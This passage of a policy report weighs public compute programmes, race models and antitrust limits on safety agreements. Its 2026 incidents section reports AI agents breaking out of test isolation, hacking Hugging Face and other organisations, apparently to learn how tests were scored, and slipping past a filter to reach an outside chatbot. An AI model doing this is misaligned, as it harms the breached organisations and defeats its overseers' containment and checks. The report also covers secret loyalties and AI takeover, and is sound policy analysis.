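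The funding is small. Bruch (2026), writing for the San Diego Supercomputer Center, reports a five-year, $35 million award for a centre to coordinate the resource. NSF is also offering $100 million for up to ten regional hubs. That money is for coordination and training, while states, universities, companies and donors are to contribute most of the computing resources.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, created a consortium to design a public cloud called CalCompute and required a report by January 2027. The law made this work conditional on later funding from the legislature. The UK's AI Research Resource already has supercomputers that researchers and some small companies can apply to use. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost about £225 million. The British government aims to increase the resource's capacity twentyfold by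 2030.

The EU's planned "AI gigafactories" are much larger. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four medium-sized sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each. Together they would have at least 600,000 chips, for a planned investment of €30 billion.

Private companies would pay for most of this. The EU and the participating countries promise to buy compute time once a site is running, rather than finance its construction. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that the countries must at least match them. If a hypothetical site cost €4.5 billion, including €2.5 billion for computing equipment, the EU could buy up to €425 million of compute time.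 An equal purchase by the countries would bring the public total to 34% of the equipment cost, but only 19% of the whole site's cost. Only €1 billion of EU money is firm so far, and another €4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027.

The project is also late. The European Commission announced it in February 2025 and opened the bidding in July 2026. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the EU had postponed the November deadline after receiving no bids. Companies now have until 30 December to bid for the large sites and until February 2027 for the medium-sized ones. The sites should begin operating within 18 months of selection, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), so they are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

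| Programme | Scale | Who can use it | Aim it can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR | $35 million over five years for coordination; partners supply the compute | Researchers, educators and students | Academic research |
| CalCompute | Still at the design stage in the 2025 law | Mainly researchers, under the law's plan | Academic research, and possibly a public alternative |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 chips in its largest machine in 2025 | Researchers and some small companies | Academic research and some small firms |
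| EU gigafactories | At least 600,000 chips across seven sites, none yet built | Researchers, public bodies and companies | A public alternative; a frontier rival only if it gets most of a large site |

The gigafactories were supposed to serve frontier developers, but Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* found that only leading AI developers have enough work to fill such sites, and that Europe has just one such developer, Mistral. It recommends that the gigafactories serve many smaller customers. Co-author Julia Hess told Science|Business in 2025 that training frontier models in the gigafactories was "no longer really on the table, at least in the short-term".

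Private companies are building much larger data centers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. That is enough to run roughly 675,000 H100s, more than 120 times the number of chips in Isambard-AI. According to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026), Portugal's government has promised the country's gigafactory bid a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes. This could deliver at most 260 megawatts, just over a quarter of Colossus 2's power.

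The gap in spending is even wider. Tom's Hardware put the planned 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, or almost $2 billion a day. At that rate, they spend as much as the NAIRR centre's five-year award in about 25 minutes. The €30 billion gigafactory investment, most of it private, equals less than three weeks of their spending.

### One-off and lasting support

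In the two-firm example, a grant of 100 units at the start brings the rival level with the leader. If the leader still doubles its compute every year and the rival still grows by 50%, the ratio after *t* years is

(2 / 1.5)^*t*.

The ratio returns to two after ln 2 / ln (4/3) ≈ 2.4 years, assuming the rival can reinvest what it earns from the granted units. If the government instead gives the rival 100 units on a public machine that never grows, the ratio returns to two after about 18 months.

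The last column of the table shows the grants needed to keep the firms equal throughout.

| Year | Leader | Rival after one grant | Ratio | Grant needed that year to stay level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 1.33 | 100 |
| 2 | 800 | 450 | 1.78 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 675 | 2.37 | 400 |

The single grant still helps in year 3, when the ratio would otherwise be 4.74. But it does not stop the ratio from rising. To keep the firms level, the government has to make up the difference in their growth every year:

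annual grant = (leader's growth rate − rival's growth rate) × rival's compute a year earlier.

By year 3 the grants total 800 units, and the annual grant keeps doubling for as long as the leader's compute does. Even if compute became 30% cheaper each year, the government's costs would still rise by 40% a year.

As with a break-up, how long the effect lasts depends on why the firms were growing at different rates. If only a lack of compute held the rival back, one large grant might let it keep up without further help. Otherwise the gap will reopen when the grants stop. Since officials can't be sure which is true, they could grant compute in stages and continue only if the rival's own revenue is catching up.

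Lasting support would therefore need a budget that grows with the frontier, a commitment of several years and only one or two recipients. It would also need to help the rival find customers for its models, for example through government contracts, because only revenue can eventually replace the grants. The gigafactory plan does not meet these conditions. Its second phase would multiply the sites' processing capacity by 2.5 to 3 if the money becomes available, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. A leader that doubled its compute every year would grow as much in 16 to 19 months.

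### A public option

A public option is a service that the government offers alongside private ones, as it does with libraries. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman recommend public options at several levels of the AI supply chain. They expect these to increase competition, influence prices and guarantee basic access that other companies can build on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, and companies that use open-source models still need somewhere to run them. A public cloud would give those companies another supplier.

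A public cloud's effect on prices would depend on its size. For example, private clouds might charge $3 for an hour on one chip while a public cloud charges its cost of $2. If the public cloud can serve only 2% of demand, it will soon be full and everyone else will still pay about $3. If it can serve 30%, private clouds will probably have to cut prices to keep customers.

A public compute service could limit a lead without training frontier models. It could run open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, and sell access at cost. Customers who did not need the best model would have a cheap alternative, so the leader would have less profit to reinvest. But, as with price regulation, the leader's rivals could suffer more than the leader. A public option is therefore better at protecting users from high prices than at keeping a second developer at the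 frontier.

### A joint project of middle powers

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose that mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", build frontier models together. The countries would share the large fixed cost of training, and each would pay to run the models for its own users.

No bridge power has much compute of its own. In October 2025 the United States had about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, while the other six G7 countries had 79,000 combined. According to the blueprint, importing American or Chinese models would expose countries to restrictions or a complete cut-off, and avoiding those models would cause their economies and armed forces to fall behind. National champions would be expensive and would duplicate each other's work.

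The partners would pool researchers as well as compute, and share the cost of preparing data. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This overstates the talent available, because it includes people who work in America and would have to be willing to move. Abecassis and colleagues also want the project to focus on promising methods that need less compute, citing DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the frontier while spending less.

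Cost is the main difficulty. The blueprint projects that the leading compute cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from $0.5 billion. A €4–5 billion gigafactory opening in 2028 would cost about a quarter as much as the leading cluster. Ten countries could jointly match the leading cluster for about $2 billion each, but if costs kept growing at the same rate, each country's share would be about $7.5 billion by 2030. Abecassis and colleagues accept that staying at the frontier would be harder than reaching it and would probably take significantly more investment.

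The project would also start from behind. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. At 14 Epoch index points a year, that is a gap of 7 to 14 points. Closing it through compute alone would take roughly three to nine times as much training compute, so the project would depend heavily on better methods.

Airbus, one of the blueprint's precedents, shows that governments can create a lasting rival. It began in 1970 with support from several European governments and first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. But an airliner can stay in production for decades, while a frontier model may be out of date within months. A joint AI project would have to make decisions much faster than its member governments usually agree on budgets. The blueprint's plan depended on having five gigafactories by 2027, but none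 will be ready by then.

### Dependence on American chips

Public compute may change who owns the data centres without changing who supplies them. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the chips would still be American. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders get hardware, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Nvidia depends on TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print the smallest circuits. During a shortage, public purchases could also raise prices or leave fewer chips for private rivals.

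A rival is still safer depending on a chipmaker than on the leader. Nvidia profits from having many customers, and chips that a country already has are harder to withdraw than access to a model. The greater risk is a change in American export policy. Under the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule, Portugal's ordinary quota for 2025 to 2027 would have been about 50,000 H100-equivalents, half of what one large gigafactory needs. Companies could have exceeded the quota only with Washington's approval. Buying from several chipmakers reduces dependence on one company but doesn't remove the export risk while all of them are American.

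### Political allocation

Governments that pay for compute want some of it in their own countries. Eighteen of the EU's 27 members have pledged about €3 billion for the gigafactories, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The EU expects to spread the seven gigafactories over at least seven countries. A Nordic and Baltic consortium would divide one gigafactory between four countries, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. Dispersed sites can serve customers well, but they are less suited to training one very large model, which requires fast connections between chips.

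Open competitions and independent reviewers can limit favouritism. They work best for academic research, where many projects each need a little computing time and a bad decision wastes only a small part of the budget. A frontier programme would have to give most of its compute to one developer, so one bad decision could waste nearly all of it. The government could publish the criteria in advance, review the award every year and move the compute to another developer if the first fell behind.

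### Subsidies for companies that don't need them

Public money might pay for compute that companies would have bought anyway. The German retail group Schwarz is building a data centre near Berlin without waiting for EU support, according to The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. If a rival receives 100 units of compute but would have bought 60 itself, the programme adds only 40.

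Other companies seem to need help. Deutsche Telekom has said it will take part only if industry and government customers guarantee demand. The EU's promise to buy compute is meant to provide part of that guarantee, and the public gets computing time for its money. The slow bidding suggests the support may be too small or uncertain to change many companies' plans. Fakti.bg reports that bidders doubt whether enough companies will rent compute to train their own models. Bidders also object to splitting capacity equally between training and inference, because they estimate current demand at about 30% training and 70% inference.

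A larger danger is that the support could help the leader. The EU would let large global cloud companies rent capacity in the gigafactories to attract customers, but Open Future notes that the project is supposed to reduce these companies' dominance. In the two-firm example, public support might pay for a new site with 100 units. If the rival gets all of them, the two firms are equal. If a cloud company rents 60 for the leader and the rival gets only 40, the leader has 260 units and the rival 140, so the ratio falls only from 2 to 1.86. A programme meant to narrow a lead would have to exclude the leader and its affiliates or limit their share of the capacity.

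### One more developer in the race

Giving a frontier rival public compute adds a competitor, which could make AI more dangerous if more competitors mean more racing. But the government would have more control over this developer than over one that relied on private money. It could make each year's compute depend on security checks, independent testing and published safety research, and stop supplying the developer if it broke the rules. These conditions are credible only if the government is willing to let the developer it supports fall behind. Compute for academics and small companies raises much less concern about racing, as long as no user gets enough to train a frontier model.

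## Would AI be safer with fewer frontier developers?

With fewer frontier developers, there would probably be less pressure to cut testing short, and there would be fewer places to steal a powerful model from. But the remaining developers would have more power and fewer critics. In most economic models of the race, having fewer developers is safer, though in one of them, a rule that binds every developer reduces risk far more than removing a competitor does. The question matters because the tools discussed so far (break-ups, mandated sharing and public compute) would all keep more developers at the frontier.

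### The case for few developers

The argument that AI would be safer with fewer frontier developers rests on five claims. There would be less pressure to neglect safety, fewer targets for thieves and fewer separate decisions to take a dangerous risk. Governments could oversee the industry more easily, and the leader could use its lead to take more care.

Developers that fear losing a race have a reason to spend less time on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that OpenAI's Charter expresses concern about AI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". But competition can also reward safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, notes that rivals may scrutinise each other's systems or publish safety research to look more responsible.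 A Civitas Institute article argues that competition rewards safety if customers can judge each product's risks, and that disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 are making those risks easier to judge. However, customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people than for AI that behaves well in their own work.

A thief who wants a frontier model needs to break into only one company. A reader of Forethought's analysis illustrated this with invented figures. If an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing from a single merged project and a 33% chance against each of three separate companies, it has a 70% chance of succeeding against at least one of the three. The three would be as safe as the merged project only if each cut the attacker's chance to about 21%. The number of companies matters less if security is very bad everywhere. If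 a foreign state had a 95% chance against any company it chose, merging three into one would lower its chance only from almost 100% to 95%.

Regulators can inspect two companies more thoroughly than ten. But a government that depends on one developer can hardly suspend that developer's work, whereas with three it could stop one and still buy from the others. Competitors also have a reason to expose malpractice and employ people who can recognise it.

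A developer that is far ahead can stop to test its models without losing first place. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and once the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits. In one pattern of play, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up.

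Suppose the leading developer pauses when its AI is 4 units more capable than is safe. During the pause, the level of capability that is safe rises by half a unit a month, and the nearest rival advances by one unit a month. With a 6-unit lead, the developer can pause for six months before the rival catches up, which closes 3 of the 4 units. With a 2-unit lead, it can pause for only two months, which closes 1 unit. A policy that narrows the lead could therefore leave less time for caution.

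But a large lead may make the follower more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race against each other, and falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. An experiment with volunteers is weak evidence of how a company would behave, but it suggests that having few developers is safer when the others have left the frontier than when a rival is still racing to catch up.

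### How separate risks add up

Each developer decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to train or use. A reader of Forethought's analysis compares building a powerful AI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some dangerous ones. If a single dangerous AI could do irreversible harm, it would be best to build as few powerful AIs as possible.

If each of *n* developers has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one is

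1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each developer carries an independent 2% risk, the total risk is 2% with one developer and about 9.6% with five. To keep the total at 2%, each of the five would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.4%. The table shows how much the total depends on the assumptions.

| Case | Individual risks | Probability of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 2% | 2% |
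| Five developers with equal, independent risks | 2% each | 9.6% |
| Five developers with unequal, independent risks | 2%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Five developers that would all fail for the same reason | 2% each | 2% |
| One developer that takes five independent risks | 2% each | 9.6% |

In practice, developers pose unequal risks because they differ in both capability and care. The leader has the most powerful models, but a trailing company may test its weaker ones less thoroughly. The risks are also correlated. Developers use similar methods, hire each other's staff and sometimes train on each other's outputs, so one undetected flaw could affect them all.

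*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to race to deploy AI too early when their technologies are more alike. Similar technology can therefore increase the risk each developer takes, as well as making their failures overlap more.

The last row of the table shows that a merger may not reduce the total risk at all if the merged company trains as many risky models as the five companies did separately. A merger helps only if the new company takes fewer risks, takes them more carefully or stops after an early warning.

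The same arithmetic applies to good outcomes. If each of five developers had an independent 10% chance of finding a reliable way to align AI with human intentions, the chance of at least one success would be 41%. In the discussion of Forethought's analysis, one participant argued that a single responsible company could change the industry by sharing such a method, or by proving that ordinary training makes AI seek power. The reader who proposed the urn doubted that companies would give such valuable knowledge to their competitors.

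### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The best-known formal argument for fewer developers comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

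The value of *μ* determines how much a team can gain by skimping on safety. If *μ* is 1, a team with no capability and no precautions can match a team that has the highest possible capability and takes every precaution. If *μ* is 5, a team with no precautions needs a capability of at least 4 to do the same.

The model also includes enmity, *e*, which is how much a team minds losing to another and is the same for every team. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

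Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its risk of disaster is now higher by *ε*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1 / *n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

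More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The next table shows the risk when enmity is 0.5, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 5 | Five teams, *μ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
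| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, but not when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the weaker teams take most of the risks. With five teams, at least one is likely to be strong, so the winner is probably capable and careful. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two when *μ* is above about 3.8.

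When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams usually narrows that lead and so reduces safety. Frontier developers are probably between the last two rows, because they can test each other's public models but not the models their rivals keep for internal use.

In this model, teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, so a law that made developers publish their internal test scores might intensify the race by showing how close it was. When enmity between teams is low and capability gives little advantage, however, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. The model also leaves out what regulators could do with the scores.

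Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually improve safety. They also suggest reducing enmity through trust, shared technology and common aims, which would not require fewer teams. They model the race as a single contest in which only the winner can cause a disaster. They therefore leave out accidents by trailing developers, which would strengthen the case for having fewer teams, and they also omit any harm from the winner's power, which would weaken it.

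### Newer models of the race

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share of them on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

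When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race to build AGI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

In the same model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but it can also make AGI safer if there are few firms, because each can do more safety work. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, a compute cap could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

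*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the number of developers might matter. The model covers the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys the future profits of all of them.

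| Developers | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan explains these results by asking how large a reduction in danger would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay. The answer is

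*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*.

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount on future profits (0.25%), *κ* measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term rises with *N* because each developer counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. The second rises because there are more rivals to take the prize from. A month's delay must reduce the danger by 5% with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four.

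For a single developer, the formula gives just *r*, the same as for an industry under a common rule, so in this model a monopoly and a well-enforced rule are equally safe. A government that can enforce the rule would not make AI safer by also removing competitors, so the safety case for a monopoly depends on doubts about enforcement.

Voluntary restraint by one developer achieves much less. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the common rule's pace even without the rule. This supports the AI Futures Project's argument for total research transparency, though real publication would be slower and less complete.

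The size of these effects depends heavily on the inputs. Gan took the 75% risk at full speed from AI Futures Project's illustrative example rather than estimating it from data. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, a benefit of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model also fixes the share of compute that goes to safety and leaves out customer revenue and foreign rivals.

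### The case against a single project

At the extreme, the US government could merge the developers into one project or close all but the leader. Forethought tentatively concludes that this would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that it is very uncertain.

A sole developer would not have to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so everyone else might have only much weaker AI. It would also probably work very closely with the government, which would make both less independent. A law could require the project to sell access widely and submit to outside checks. But competing companies have to offer good products to survive, while a project without competitors would do so only as long as the rules lasted. Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop such a project from ignoring the rules once it became powerful enough.

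The gains in security are also uncertain. A merged project would have more money for protection and could use the government's best defences. But it would be a more valuable target, and foreign states might attack it earlier and more seriously. A very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. Forethought thinks the government could instead provide or require strong security at every company. Some readers objected that thieves would still target the company with the weakest security.

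Merging American developers would put all the country's compute in one project, which could extend its lead and so give it time to pause later. Suppose the leader has 200 units of compute and its American rivals have another 200 between them. Merging them would double the leader's compute, which is worth about 4.5 points on the Epoch index, or roughly four months of progress at the current pace. But the merger might provoke China, which could cancel that advantage by merging its own developers or trying harder to steal the model. American politicians might also find it harder to stop at the crucial moment after justifying the project as a way to beat China.

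China could copy American progress even if it made no advances of its own, and an article in Lawfare argues that racing ahead often speeds up competitors for this reason. This weakens the argument for gaining a lead and then using the extra time to be cautious, especially if the developer reveals its progress by selling its best models.

A single project might be slower for other reasons, such as bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas. One reader considered this the most important point and gave the example of nuclear fusion, where he thought progress slowed after one group won most of the funding for a single type of reactor. Another reader thought the lack of suitable materials was a more likely cause. Slower progress would make it harder to stay ahead of China but leave more time for safety research.

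### AI-enabled coups

The strongest worry about concentrated power is that a small group could use AI to seize a country. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. "AI-Enabled Coups" (Davidson et al.) argues that advanced AI could remove this safeguard by doing their work.

They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders might replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only them. Developers might build in secret loyalties, so that an AI used by the army or the civil service appears to serve the public while serving a few people. Or a small group might have exclusive access to an AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

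Having several developers makes it harder to plant secret loyalties in a model or misuse it. Competing companies can examine each other's models, and their own systems can help defend against a group that misuses one of them. But competition can also help a plotter, because a chief executive can use the race as an excuse for skipping internal checks.

The protection also depends on how close the competitors are. In the two-firm example, both developers are still operating in year 3, but one has 83% of their combined compute. If the leader also has a much better internal model, the weaker developer may be unable to detect or resist a coup. Keeping several developers in business therefore provides much less protection if one of them has a self-reinforcing lead.

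### How likely is a takeover by AI?

Critics of Forethought's conclusion argue that a takeover by AI is a bigger danger than a takeover by people. One reader pointed out that it makes little difference which people control a project if its AI later takes control from them. On this view, the competence and caution of whoever builds powerful AI first matter more than the number of developers.

The disagreement depends largely on the probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that merging the developers would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship.

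| Initial risk of AI takeover | Reduction from merging | Increase in the risk of dictatorship | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2 points | 3 points | Up 1 point |
| 50% | 12.5 points | 3 points | Down 9.5 points |

This assumes that the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen. Forethought puts the risk of disaster from misaligned AI at below 10%, which helps explain its conclusion. Someone who puts that risk at 50% could accept the rest of its analysis and still favour a merger. But the case for a merger depends on it reducing the takeover risk, which it might not do if it made the race with China worse.

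The dangers of AI-enabled coups and AI takeovers are also connected. One critic of the coup argument noted that a group trying to seize power with AI would have to trust the AI with great authority and could not easily use other people to supervise it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself, so preventing coups may also help prevent AI takeovers.

Some people who worry about AI takeover still oppose a national project because of who might run it. One reader feared the president would appoint someone who did not understand the danger. With a single project, one bad appointment could determine how the country's entire frontier AI industry handled safety.

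### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

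At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident in September. The public evidence on Meta and Google is more indirect. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Business Today reported that Google had restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which a company might do for commercial as well as safety reasons.

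Supporters of concentration can point out that two developers lost control of their agents within a few months. Each additional developer that runs such tests is another place where isolation can fail. OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India. The company had already paused some of its training in August, and a developer with no competitors might have waited longer before resuming.

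But these failures happened at two of the leading developers, so closing the trailing ones would not have prevented them. In both cases, agents reached real systems from tests that should have contained them. This suggests a common weakness in how developers test agents, and a merged company could easily have it too.

Outsiders helped to reveal what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research then published their own reports. A sole developer that controlled more of the industry might have found it easier to hide such an incident.

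Competition did not always prevent caution. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the September incident and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic was ahead on at least one major index at the time. The incidents therefore support stricter containment rules for every developer more clearly than they support having fewer developers.

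### Between one developer and many

A government could let one closely regulated developer train frontier models and have many companies adapt and sell them. In one version, the trainer would do only the initial training, the safety tests and the further training these tasks require. More than five companies would then fine-tune its models and compete for customers. The trainer could not sell products, lobby politicians or charge monopoly prices. This resembles the structural separation discussed earlier, but it divides the industry between training and sales.

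The arrangement would end the domestic race to train larger models while preserving competition in products. It would also break the revenue loop if a regulator set the trainer's income. But the trainer could still use the best model for its own research, so the research loop would remain. A hidden flaw or secret loyalty in that model could also spread to every company that used it. Outside auditors would need access to the training process, because testing the finished products might not reveal the problem.

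Another option is to keep several developers but require each to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. Forethought counts this as multiple-developer regulation, while one reader thought that such detailed control would amount to centralisation. It would differ from centralisation in practice because several companies would keep their own staff, compute and models. If the central body favoured one of them, the others could object and would still have the means to compete.

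The government could also limit how far ahead the leader gets. Forethought suggests making the leader sell rivals the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute of its best one, where effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Using the earlier estimate of 4.5 index points per doubling, a tenfold difference is worth about 15 points, or roughly 13 months of progress at the current pace. Rivals would never be further behind than that, but each sale would add another place the weights could be stolen from. Providing cheap access to nearly the best models would carry less of that risk.

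Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a cautious public developer can improve outcomes in some circumstances, even though it adds a competitor. UChicago Harris explains that such a project could encourage private developers to be more careful. It would need a real chance of winning, because private companies could ignore a project that was far behind. The small public programmes described in the previous section are therefore unlikely to have this effect.

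An international project that included both the United States and China could reduce the race between them, while a purely American project might make it worse. Several governments would share control, so no single leader could easily turn the AI against the others. But every partner would have a reason to use what its researchers learned in a secret national project. The partners would need to monitor large data centres outside the project as well as the work inside it. They would also have to agree on who could use the finished AI and who could order it to stop.

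## Should rivals be allowed to agree to slow down?

Under US law, rival developers can already warn each other about threats and do safety research together. They probably cannot agree to train or release models more slowly, even for good reasons, unless the government gives them legal authority. In 2026, AI companies, their customers and federal officials argued over whether that should change.

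### Why a safety agreement can look like a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to compete less, usually by raising prices or cutting output. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements to hold back innovation can violate it. Section 1 applies even if none of the companies is dominant, unlike the rules on monopolisation.

An agreement to slow down could be very profitable. In an earlier example, four developers each spent $30 billion a year on new models. If all four agreed to halve that spending, they would save $60 billion a year between them. None would lose customers to a faster rival in the group, and each model would earn money for longer before a better one replaced it. The developers would gain all this even if the slowdown made no one safer.

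Courts judge agreements between rivals in one of two ways. Some, such as price fixing and simple agreements to restrict output, are illegal "per se", which means the court does not consider their effects or motives. For most others, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks this choice would determine whether an agreement to slow AI was legal, because a safety justification would be unlikely to save one that a court treated as a simple restriction of output.

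Even the rule of reason may not help developers who agree to slow down much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the rule of reason does not allow the claim that competition is itself harmful. Developers who argued that racing is dangerous would be making much the same claim. They would do better to argue that cooperation improves their products or helps customers compare them, but that argument fits everyday reliability better than protection against catastrophes.

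Carmakers have already faced antitrust cases over agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American manufacturers of using a programme for sharing pollution-control technology to delay its introduction. The manufacturers settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the three companies had not fixed prices.

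### From shared warnings to joint limits

Sharing information about threats carries the least legal risk. One developer might tell the others about a trick that makes models ignore their safety training, or about how an AI agent escaped from a test. The recipients can protect themselves without learning the sender's prices, costs or plans.

The line between legitimate and anticompetitive cooperation is less clear when the threat is also a competitor. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, would not comment on the project but said the division monitored such matters. Stopping theft is legitimate, but copying also helps followers catch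 up, so cooperating to stop it can protect the leaders' position.

Common safety standards are riskier because they can keep products off the market. *The "Safety" Cartel*, by aicentral, points out that a developer that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to the makers. A standard carries less antitrust risk if outsiders can help write it, it rests on published evidence and each company decides for itself whether to adopt it.

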